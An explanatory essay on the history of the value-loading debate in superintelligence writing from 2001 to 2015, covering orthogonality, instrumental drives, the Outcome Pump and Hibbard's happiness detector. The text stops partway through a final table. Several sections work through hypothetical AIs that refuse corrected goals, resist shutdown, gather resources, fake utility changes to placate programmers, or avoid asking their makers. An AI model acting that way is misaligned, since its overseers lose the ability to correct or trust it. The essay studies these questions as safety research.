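# Value loading in early superintelligence writing and the "logical infallibility" critique

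## Machine goals and the writers who argued about them

Value loading is the task of giving a machine chosen values so that it pursues them as its own goals. Between 2001 and 2015, a few researchers and philosophers argued over how hard this would be if the machine were far more intelligent than its makers, and what would happen if the makers made a mistake. The psychologist Gary Marcus brought a version of this worry to a general audience in the New Yorker in 2012. He wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip" (dopamine is a brain chemical associated with reward). Marcus compared such a computer to a genie that grants a wish as spoken but misses what the wisher wanted. Richard Loosemore (2014) quoted the passage in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* and based his paper's title on it.

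Some people accept the example because the computer would be doing what its program specified. The program mentioned pleasure but left out consent, variety and everything else people care about, and a drip delivers pleasure. Others find the example absurd because a machine able to overpower humanity would need an excellent understanding of people, and would therefore know that nobody had asked for a drip. Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York State, became the most persistent defender of this second view. He pointed out that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone's brain, and he saw no reason to call the same proposal superintelligent when a machine produced it.

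Both camps agree that the drip would be a catastrophe and that the programmers never intended it. They disagree about how a machine's understanding of its programmers affects what it does.

### What a goal is, for a machine

Marcus's computer is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Loosemore describes as a system that can learn new concepts, interact with physical objects and behave with coherent purpose in the real world. No AGI existed in 2014, and by Loosemore's account the consensus was that none was close. A superintelligence is an AI much smarter than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, is the writer most closely associated with concern about superintelligence. He wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) that being concerned about superintelligence did not mean thinking it would arrive soon.

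The usual way to describe the goals of such a machine is with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the machine prefers. No machine can be certain what its actions will bring about, so it has to weigh each outcome by its probability. The result is the expected utility of an action:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here *a* is an action and *s* is a possible outcome of it. P(s | a) is the probability the machine assigns to that outcome if it takes the action, and U(s) is the outcome's utility. The machine multiplies the two for each outcome, adds up the products (Σ), and takes the action with the highest total.

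Here is how this works in Marcus's example, with invented numbers. Suppose the machine's utility function counts units of human pleasure, and a plan of better medicine and shorter working hours has a 90 per cent chance of producing 100 units and a 10 per cent chance of producing 20. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. The drip would produce 1,000 units if it worked and none if people stopped it. With a 50 per cent chance of success, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500, so the machine chooses the drip. If the machine were weaker and the drip had only a 5 per cent chance of success, its expected utility would fall to 50 and the machine would choose the medical plan. The utility function is the same in both cases. People's objections to the drip affect the calculation only through the chance that they will stop it.

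The formula separates the machine's beliefs, P, from its preferences, U. Yudkowsky stressed this separation and traced it to David Hume, who observed in 1739 that writers slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Yudkowsky argued that a utility function contains information that no set of beliefs supplies. Two machines could agree on every fact about the universe, yet one could prefer a happy, diverse civilisation to a universe of paperclips and the other the reverse. This argument concerns which machines are possible and does not address which ones engineers would be likely to build. Loosemore denied that a general intelligence had to run on an explicit sum of this kind.

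A machine's goals can also be final or instrumental. It pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because doing so helps with a final one. For Marcus's computer, pleasure is final, while manufacturing needles would be instrumental. Filing a tax return is a more everyday instrumental goal. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, and that one would not normally credit them with a "drive" to do it.

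In the same paper, Bostrom defines intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Much of the later dispute depends on this definition. Under it, a machine can be stupid about how to deliver pleasure, but its goal of delivering pleasure is neither clever nor stupid. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever. In everyday speech, intelligence also includes some good sense about what is worth doing, so it sounds contradictory to call a machine brilliant if its final goal is to count sand.

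### The writers and their texts, 2001 to 2015

The first two texts date from 2001. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, normally wrote about computer visualisation, but he devoted a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), to making very powerful machines safe. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he disliked the thought of a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He wanted machines whose basic emotion was love for all humans. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones as innate values. Hibbard also warned against reducing the values to one number, such as average human happiness, since that might reward a machine for behaviour that caused the deaths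 of unhappy people.

In June of the same year, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design study, through the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* credits him with coining the term "Friendly AI". KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The capital F marks a technical use. Yudkowsky meant outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, and he did not assume the machine would have anything like the human instinct for friendship. He also ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because he thought it would fail in the long run.

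He had in mind a seed AI, the first, limited version of a self-improving system, whose code humans write. It improves its own design, the improved version does the same, and this may take it far past the human level very quickly by human standards. The programmers therefore write the seed's goals before anything superintelligent exists to advise them. *Creating Friendly AI* already contains a scenario similar to the dopamine drip. In it, an AI with the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky recalled hearing this scenario from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

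The argument took its more general form in 2008 with a conference paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and gather resources unless their designers took steps against it. He posted the abstract in late 2007, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on AGI in February 2008. He presented it in Memphis on 3 March and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

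Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" also appeared in 2008. It criticized Hibbard's proposal by describing a machine that learns to value smiling faces and ends up covering the galaxy in microscopic ones. Hibbard had seen an earlier version and replied in 2006 that a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human being. His reply was the same as the second reaction to Marcus's example, which Marcus gave six years later. Yudkowsky answered Hibbard in 2011 in "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI".

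Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, joined the debate in May 2012 with *The Superintelligent Will*. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had already written an introductory FAQ in which a superintelligence with the goal of maximising happiness rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In a scholarly paper, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), he and Louie Helm drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify.

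Marcus's article followed in November. It was mostly about driverless cars and robot soldiers, as a reader remarked on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place. In the post, *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, the reader also noted that Marcus had linked his line about the genie to a Singularity Institute paper, the chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm. So his example was a popular version of an argument MIRI had been making for years.

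Loosemore answered Marcus the same year in an article for the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He took the prospect of superintelligence seriously, and wrote a chapter with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", for the book that also contained Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. But he disputed others' predictions of how such machines would behave. Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong writer who later worked for MIRI, replied to him in 2013 that a machine might understand its makers perfectly and still have no reason to act on what it understood.

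Loosemore's fullest statement exists in three versions. He presented the academic paper at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) at Stanford on 24–26 March 2014. He believed that all the frightening scenarios assumed an AI would act on its conclusions even when evidence showed them to be mistaken, and in the paper he named this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A longer and more combative version went online on 24 July. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also came out in 2014 and soon became the standard statement of the opposing case.

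The last version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, is a revised essay that Loosemore posted on LessWrong in May 2015, and some of its claims are milder. In the AAAI paper, he predicts that a badly designed AGI would notice the contradiction in its own design and modify itself "to make itself safe". In the 2015 essay, the machine makes itself "less unstable, and (probably) safer". He also calls the inconsistency in the happy-jars story "prima facie", where he had earlier called it "glaring". Where the versions differ, the 2015 wording better reflects what he was prepared to defend.

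Loosemore also complained that his opponents supported their scenarios mainly by citing one another. The complaint has some basis. Bostrom's 2012 paper cites Yudkowsky on the difficulty of loading values and Omohundro on instrumental goals, and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worked at the same small institute. This does not make the arguments wrong, but agreement among these writers is weaker evidence for a scenario than several independent analyses would be.

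### Goals as something programmers write

Nearly everyone in this debate pictured a goal as something a programmer puts into a machine on purpose. Bostrom's list of ways to predict what a superintelligence would do begins with the case in which it stably pursues a goal "set by the programmers". Muehlhauser and Helm discuss the proposal to program an AI's goals to match what we want before the AI improves itself beyond our control. Yudkowsky's 2015 summary was that "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted."

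Bostrom had used the term "value-loading problem" by 2012, in a footnote saying that even someone who knew how to build an intelligent machine might find it hard to give it a goal that respects human beings. Yudkowsky credits him with the term and uses it more narrowly, for the problem of building superintelligences that want outcomes that are good over the long run.

The picture was natural at the time because no general-purpose system had been trained on human text, so no machine had learned what people mean by "pleasure" or "happiness" from the way they write about it. Anyone who wanted a machine to promote happiness had to define it or build a detector. Nor could anyone test a proposed solution, since Yudkowsky conceded that the algorithms of 2015 were not smart enough to show most of the difficulties he foresaw. The drip, the jars and the smiley faces are all thought experiments, and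 so are most of the replies to them.

Not everyone expected goals to be written by hand. Hibbard's machines were to learn what happiness looks like, and Yudkowsky aimed his smiley-face example at that kind of learning. In his 2015 version, the machine studies examples of happy, smiling humans that its makers have labelled as valuable. Some people close to MIRI also doubted that the first AGI would have a tidy design. In an October 2013 conversation about the institute's strategy, recorded by Open Philanthropy (2013), one participant thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would be very different from a system built with safety in mind from the beginning.

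## Why a goal-driven machine keeps the goal it was given

Omohundro meant his argument about drives to cover kluges too. In his Memphis talk, he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and he said he did not care whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. As an example, he argued that a powerful enough chess-playing robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", trying to stop people from unplugging it, breaking into other computers to copy itself, and stealing resources.

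These aims follow from the robot's goal of playing chess and a few facts about the world, without anyone giving them to it. A faster algorithm would improve every later game, so the robot has a reason to rewrite its own code. If its designers put barriers around the code, it would treat them as another problem to solve, and might build a second program to do what the first cannot. Space, time, matter and free energy help with chess and with almost everything else, and a utility function that counts only chess assigns no penalty to taking them from people. The robot also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, noted that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this last point to his friends.

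Even a modest goal can lead a machine to keep acquiring resources indefinitely. Bostrom imagines a machine whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the machine keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom says this depends on the resources being easy to acquire. An agent that lacks advanced technology or has strong rivals may not find expansion worthwhile.

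Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and he thought careful designers could counteract them. The drive to protect the utility function matters most for value loading, because it would stop the machine from repairing a bad goal or letting its makers repair it.

### How the machine scores a correction

A self-improving system changes its own code, and a careless change could alter what it pursues. Omohundro described an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. Few changes could be worse by the standard of its original goal. A self-improving system therefore has a reason to work out exactly what its goals are, write them down and protect them.

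Suppose Marcus's computer has a utility function U that counts units of human pleasure. Its makers see their mistake and offer a corrected function, V, which also gives weight to consent and to the other things people care about. The computer predicts both futures. If it keeps U, it will go on to produce 100 units of pleasure. If it accepts V, its later self will ask permission and leave most people alone, and only 20 units will result. It scores the offer like this:

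Value of accepting V = Σ P(s | its later self pursues V) × U(s) = 20

The last term is U because the computer still has U when it makes the choice. Keeping U scores 100, so the computer refuses to switch to V. V might reverse the ranking, scoring the first future 5 and the second 90, but the computer doesn't use V to decide.

The makers' request can change the computer's predictions but not U. Suppose they try to switch the computer off if it refuses, and succeed with probability p. Shutdown produces no pleasure, so refusing is worth 100 × (1 − p), which is less than the 20 from accepting when p is above 0.8. The computer would therefore accept the correction if it could not defend itself, but refuse if it were strong enough to keep p below 0.8. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a milder case, in which the chess robot refuses to have checkers added to its goal.

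In the Memphis talk, Omohundro listed three exceptions, which arise because the utility function is itself a physical thing in the world. A function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function has the value zero. A function might also take up so much memory that the machine gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Omohundro thought both cases unlikely. He was more interested in a suggestion from the researcher Carl Shulman that a machine could add a taste for revenge to its utility function and show the function to an opponent, who would then believe its threats. In all three cases, the machine changes its function because the change scores better under its current function.

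Some people expected machines to bypass their goals, like the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and stopped eating. Omohundro replied that this depends on how the programmers write the goal. A robot built to maximise the number in its register of games won can increase that number directly, but doing so gains nothing for a robot whose goal refers to actual games.

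### Orthogonality and goal-content integrity

Goal preservation explains why a machine would keep a bad goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent machine could have such a goal in the first place, because almost any final goal could, in principle, belong to an agent of almost any intelligence. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with each point representing a possible agent.

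Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action supports the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. A machine could still be superb at prediction and planning while lacking whatever faculty such understanding requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could be an excellent planner either way. The argument works for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which his critics would dispute.

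Bostrom's wording allows for exceptions because a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that any given goal would be easy to install. It therefore does not give the probability that a real project will end up with a bad goal. To address that probability, Bostrom needs a separate claim that simple goals, such as calculating pi, are probably easier to build in than human values.

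Bostrom calls goal preservation "goal-content integrity." An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This reason applies only to final goals. An intelligent agent revises its instrumental goals all the time as it learns. For software, Bostrom considers goal-content integrity more fundamental than survival, since a program can let one copy disappear if another carries on with the same goal.

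His exceptions, which overlap with Omohundro's, include the resources needed to store a goal and the advantage of showing others a goal they can trust. He adds that other people may have preferences about an agent's goals, and that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. This last exception matters for repairing a machine's goals, because a machine whose final goal was to have the goals its makers intended would welcome a correction. But someone would first have to load that final goal successfully.

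*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines how far the exception for trust might extend. In its scenario, a paperclip-making AI is still weak when its frightened programmers consider switching it off. A promise to look after them would not be believable, because the AI would break it once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, expecting to make more paperclips that way than if they shut it down. It would prefer to fake the change, but the risk of discovery is too high.

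Miller and his co-authors concluded that a strong orthogonality thesis, in which intelligence and goals vary freely in every environment, is false, but that a weaker version holds, in which almost every pairing of the two is possible in some environment. The exception they found, in which a machine changes its own utility function, requires other agents who can inspect that function and whose treatment of the machine matters to it. This gives little reassurance about superintelligence, because they expected an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent to keep the function it had.

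### Formal tests of goal preservation

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) reached Omohundro's conclusion mathematically, although he had rejected Yudkowsky's smiley-face scenario five years earlier. He showed that an agent that scores its possible future selves by its present utility function has an optimal strategy that leaves the function unchanged. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) then investigated what an agent must be like for this to hold, comparing three kinds of agent that could each rewrite themselves in any way at any time.

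| Agent | Function it uses to score the future | Does it foresee how a rewrite changes its later choices? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each later moment | Makes no difference | Changes its goal to one it cannot fail |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

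In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. The hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, so it types the command, after which every moment will score 1 whatever happens on the board. The realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function. It predicts that its later self would stop trying to win and so would win less often, so it doesn't type the command.

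Only the realistic agent, therefore, has Omohundro's drive. Everitt and colleagues admitted that it is "nearly tautological" that this agent performs well by its original function, because the definition already says that it scores the future by that function. The theorem also doesn't settle whether the agent would tamper with the chessboard program to make it report false wins. The result does give a precise condition for the drive, and the other two agents show what happens without it. Neither of them repairs a bad goal. The hedonistic agent replaces the mistaken function with one that anything satisfies, and the ignorant agent changes its function at random, if at all. The realistic agent resists its designers if they got the original function wrong and try to replace it.

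Uncertainty about values does not automatically remove the resistance. Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute, gave an example in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it should bake cakes and a 50% chance that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths, which are worth 0.5 and 1.5 by its current values. The average is 1, so it does not ask.

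The agent's mistake is to use its old values to score what it will do after hearing the answer. Armstrong showed that it can instead score each outcome by the values that would be correct given that answer. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. But if it can already predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1 and it prefers not to learn the answer. Armstrong's other solution was an agent that is indifferent to approved changes in its values, so it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging them.

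*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that it would not be irrational for a machine to give up its goal. On this view, rationality about means requires an agent to pursue only the goals it has, so once it has dropped a goal, not achieving it is no longer a failure by the agent's own standard. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button, so if she doesn't press it, she neglects a necessary means while she still has the goal. The critic seems right about the realistic agent, which cares now whether the wall ends up blue, but Southan and his co-authors are right that merely having a goal does not make an agent realistic in this sense. In the same discussion, one of them accepted that a machine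 might preserve its goals for other reasons.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposed that a superintelligence's desires were drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices they would tend to favour. He found a bias towards preserving desires, as Bostrom had predicted, but none towards survival or acquiring resources as such. A bias here means only better odds than chance. Gallow also constructed a counterexample in which a machine wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button gives it the goal of pressing the other. Pressing the left button therefore both serves its goal and changes it. Goal preservation is the best supported of the drives, but it is still only a tendency.

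### Whether a real machine would be a maximiser

The argument so far applies to an ideal agent that maximises a definite utility function. Omohundro also argued for the further premise that a real machine would be such an agent. He pointed out that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. According to a theorem from economics, an agent avoids every such loss only if it behaves as though it were maximising expected utility. Competitors exploit only the weaknesses they happen to find, but a self-improving machine could look for all its own weaknesses and remove them.

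Bostrom doubted that the pressure was so strong. An agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that never meets one, or never bets, may have little reason to make its beliefs consistent. The theorem also does not imply that a machine will resist correction. As Everitt and colleagues noted, any pattern of behaviour is optimal for some utility function, even if that function only rewards following the pattern. A machine that accepts every correction from its makers therefore also counts as a maximiser. The argument for resistance applies only to a machine whose utility function scores what happens in the world well into the future, and the theorem does not show that engineers will build that kind.

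A 2018 post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems site, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, made the related objection that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space for which its programmers defined it. A chess program compares only chess moves, so disabling its off switch is never among its options. This describes ordinary chess programs well but has less force against Omohundro's robot, which he assumed could model the effects of its actions on the wider world. Some years before the post, Loosemore had objected on different grounds that the drives presuppose the infallibility he rejected.

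The mathematician Olle Häggström examined the whole framework in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). One of his challenges concerns goals that refer to themselves, like Bostrom's example of the mind that wants to be stupid. Another, from the physicist Max Tegmark, is that as a machine learns more about the world, the terms of its goal may turn out to refer to nothing. A machine told to save souls would face this problem if it concluded that there were none, and preserving its goal would not help it decide what to do next. Häggström also considered moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, which a superintelligence might discover and act on. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive" but serious enough to call for caution about any prediction the theory makes.

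His remaining challenge is that people often do not know what their final goals are, and sometimes knowingly change them. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not care much about children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post, also uses human behavior to test the drive for self-improvement. Omohundro cited people who try to improve themselves as evidence for his theory, but the case study also considers people who give up high-powered careers or distrust learning on religious grounds. If the theory is right, either superintelligent machines will have different motives from these people, or these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

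## How a written or trained goal departs from the intention

A machine that protects its goal is dangerous only if the goal is wrong. Between 2006 and 2011, Yudkowsky argued that the goal would probably be wrong, even if the machine's makers knew what they wanted and their code ran exactly as written. He applied this argument to both written goals and goals learned from examples.

### The Outcome Pump

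Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of a written goal uses an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump instead of an AI. The device, described in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If its owner connects it to a coin and chooses heads, the owner will only ever see heads.

The Pump can also make an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose it resets 99 per cent of the futures in which a fair coin lands heads and 1 per cent of those in which it lands tails. Tails then becomes 99 times as likely as heads. Yudkowsky calls the rule that sets these percentages the future function, and it serves as a utility function. If the Pump is connected to a machine that dispenses money, the owner might set a reset probability of 99.999999 per cent for $10 and 99.99999 per cent for $100. A future with $100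 is then ten times as likely to avoid a reset as one with $10, and the owner does not need to know the largest sum possible.

The owner, who uses a wheelchair, sees that his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump cannot take instructions in English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software. He holds up a photograph of her, has the software pick out her whole body, and defines the future function so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast hurls her body away from the building. Every future function strongly disfavours outcomes in which the owner presses the Pump's regret button, but a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it.

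The obvious repair is to forbid explosions, but the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The wish sounds safer than it is because a human rescuer would never consider either way of getting her out. He would not blow up the building because he foresees that the explosion would kill her and he does not want her dead, not because he has a stored rule against it. An owner who keeps adding patches is writing out the results of his own judgement one case at a time, and he will run out of patience before he has covered every case.

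Her survival is also only part of what he wants. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be acceptable to save her if the family dog, a convicted murderer, or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue were lost, or if the rescue left her badly burned, or if a purple monster rescued her and left her traumatised. Most people can answer at least some of these questions, but nobody would think to put the answers into the wish. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He makes an exception for genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. A genie that already shared all of the owner's values would not need to hear a wish. Bostrom later named this kind of outcome perverse instantiation.

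In the essay's one real-life example, some early biologists thought that natural selection for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. This is good evidence that a blind search can find solutions that people overlook. But neither natural selection nor the Pump understands anything, so the essay leaves open what a machine that understood its owner would do.

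In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, which people were citing as proof that he had once expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He denied this and said he would have used an AI as the example if he had been writing about what AIs cannot do. He was writing about how much information a machine's preferences would have to contain.

### Complexity of value

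That claim is called the complexity of value. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines it for an AI whose programmers must finish its preferences in advance, and which cannot learn anything more from people about what it should want. Those preferences would have to contain a great deal of information for the AI to behave acceptably. This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, under which a superintelligence could have a terrible goal even if goodness fitted on one page of code. If goodness were that simple, though, it would be fairly easy to build a superintelligence with a good goal.

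Arbital splits the thesis into three parts. The first is that human values consist of many separate facts that no simple rule generates. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The list would be shorter if freedom mattered only because it makes people happy. A machine that cared only about happiness might give people more freedom if it had little power, but a powerful one could instead make a large number of brains and set them all to maximum happiness, without giving them any freedom.

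The second part is that no short formula can replace the list. Arbital supports this with a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and any given method can compress fewer than one in 10²⁴ of them to 990 bytes. But this calculation applies to strings chosen at random, and human values might have more structure because evolution and culture shaped them. The failure of attempts such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure is probably the better argument.

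The third part is that value is fragile, so a machine following a 95 per cent complete description of value might achieve none of it. Arbital's example is a definition of a good life that omits only the need for someone conscious to live it. A machine using that definition could fill the universe with elaborate lives that nobody experiences. Leaving out adventure would presumably do less damage, so the loss depends on what is missing.

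Arbital contrasts values with factual knowledge. Learning about the world has a simple core, which is roughly to prefer simple explanations that fit the evidence. Brains that evolved to find fruit and detect plots could therefore discover general relativity. If values have no such core, a machine can do well on many moral examples and still go wrong on one unlike any of them. This would be a serious problem for teaching a machine values by example, as Hibbard hoped to do.

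### Hibbard's happiness detector

In 2001, Hibbard proposed that machines get their values from a trained classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. This classifier would learn to recognise human happiness. Hibbard also suggested that the machines could learn to predict people's future happiness and use the predictions as values.

In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter on global risk, which compared the proposal to a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly classified all of another 100 photographs they had held back. The Pentagon then found that the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise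 the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source and warned that the story might not be true. He suggested that a network trained on smiling faces might likewise accept a tiny picture of a smiley face, which is how his galaxy of smiley faces would come about.

The two men argued about this in June on several public mailing lists. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, he wrote, it would recognize human expressions better than any person could, and tiny pictures would not fool it. He also said he had changed his design. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions about the AI's intelligence contradictory.

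Yudkowsky (2006) replied that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks. The mistake looks foolish only to someone who knows what the researchers wanted. He added that the programmers would try to correct the AI too late. While the AI was weak, it could not make the tiny faces, so nobody would have reason to label them as wrong. Once it was powerful, it could make so many that they would outweigh its programmers' frowns.

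Hibbard (2006) asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Hibbard thought the tank network was unintelligent and proved nothing about an intelligent machine. He wanted Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design, which would recognise people and their emotions as well as any human does, keep relearning as people changed, and give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. It would also count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people.

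Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can tell a photograph of a tank from one of a forest, because the pixels differ. Putting each in the right category requires information that is not in the pixels. In his example, a machine learns from three smiles labelled "plus" and from dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled "minus". Later it encounters galaxies, tiny factories and microscopic smiley faces. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all the labels, but so does a rule that also accepts the smiley faces. The training examples give no reason to prefer the first rule, and greater intelligence would not add the missing information.

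Hibbard (2006) argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as humans do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. In his view, humans understand one another because they largely agree on these classifications, and they agree that a microscopic smiley face is not a human being. He had moved to this design in 2004, with one process learning to recognise happiness from people's agreement and another learning to produce the happiness that the first recognised.

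Each man was right about a different design. In the 2001 version, engineers fix the detector before the machine becomes superintelligent, so its blind spots can survive without contradiction in a machine that is otherwise far cleverer. In the 2004 version, the detector keeps learning, so it is much harder to see why it would keep such a crude error. Yudkowsky objected that the machine in the later design could manufacture the agreement too, for example with tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

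### Why examples leave the boundary open

Yudkowsky expanded the argument in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*, which measures how little a set of examples settles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of sorting all of them into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, and the number of concepts is therefore

2^(2^65,536)

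Each labelled image rules out the half of the remaining concepts that disagree with its label. A million labels therefore reduce the exponent in the number of possible concepts by only a million, from a starting value of 2^65,536. What the machine learns depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes its algorithm favour some of the remaining concepts over others. Its makers need that bias to lead it to classify things as they would, including things they have never imagined.

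Some of the information may not exist when the machine learns. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, the American woman whose severe brain damage led to a long legal fight over whether to withdraw her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine how to judge her case, because nobody there was on life support and the people labelling the pictures would not have had to consider it. He believed that a tiny smiley face raises the same difficulty. It seems obviously not to be a smile because we know what we want the machine to do, but someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling.

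The count makes learning look harder than it has proved to be, since no algorithm picks at random from all those concepts. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2016, a network from DeepMind's AlphaGo project, trained on Go games and choosing its moves without searching ahead, won 85 per cent of its games against the strongest open-source Go program. DeepMind's full systems also used search and self-play, but the inductive bias of neural networks was clearly better than the essay suggests.

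The essay also says that the real problem of Friendly AI is "one of communication", which seems to conflict with the view that a superintelligence would have no trouble understanding us. The two claims could both be true if a machine learns its goal from a few examples while it is still limited, and understands what its teachers meant only after the goal is in place.

### A wrong boundary and a wrong target

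*Magical Categories* describes two failures that are easy to confuse in the example of a galaxy full of smiley faces. The smile detector may accept things that nobody meant to include. It may also accept exactly what its makers would call a smile, even though they cared about something other than smiles.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a maximiser reaches each of them. Suppose a machine has 7,000 kilograms of matter and adds up the scores its smile detector gives to everything it makes.

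| What the machine makes | Score for each | Mass of each | How many | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling people | 0.97 | 70 kg | 100 | 97 |
| Microscopic pictures | 0.98 | 1 billionth of a gram | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 6.9 × 10¹⁵ |
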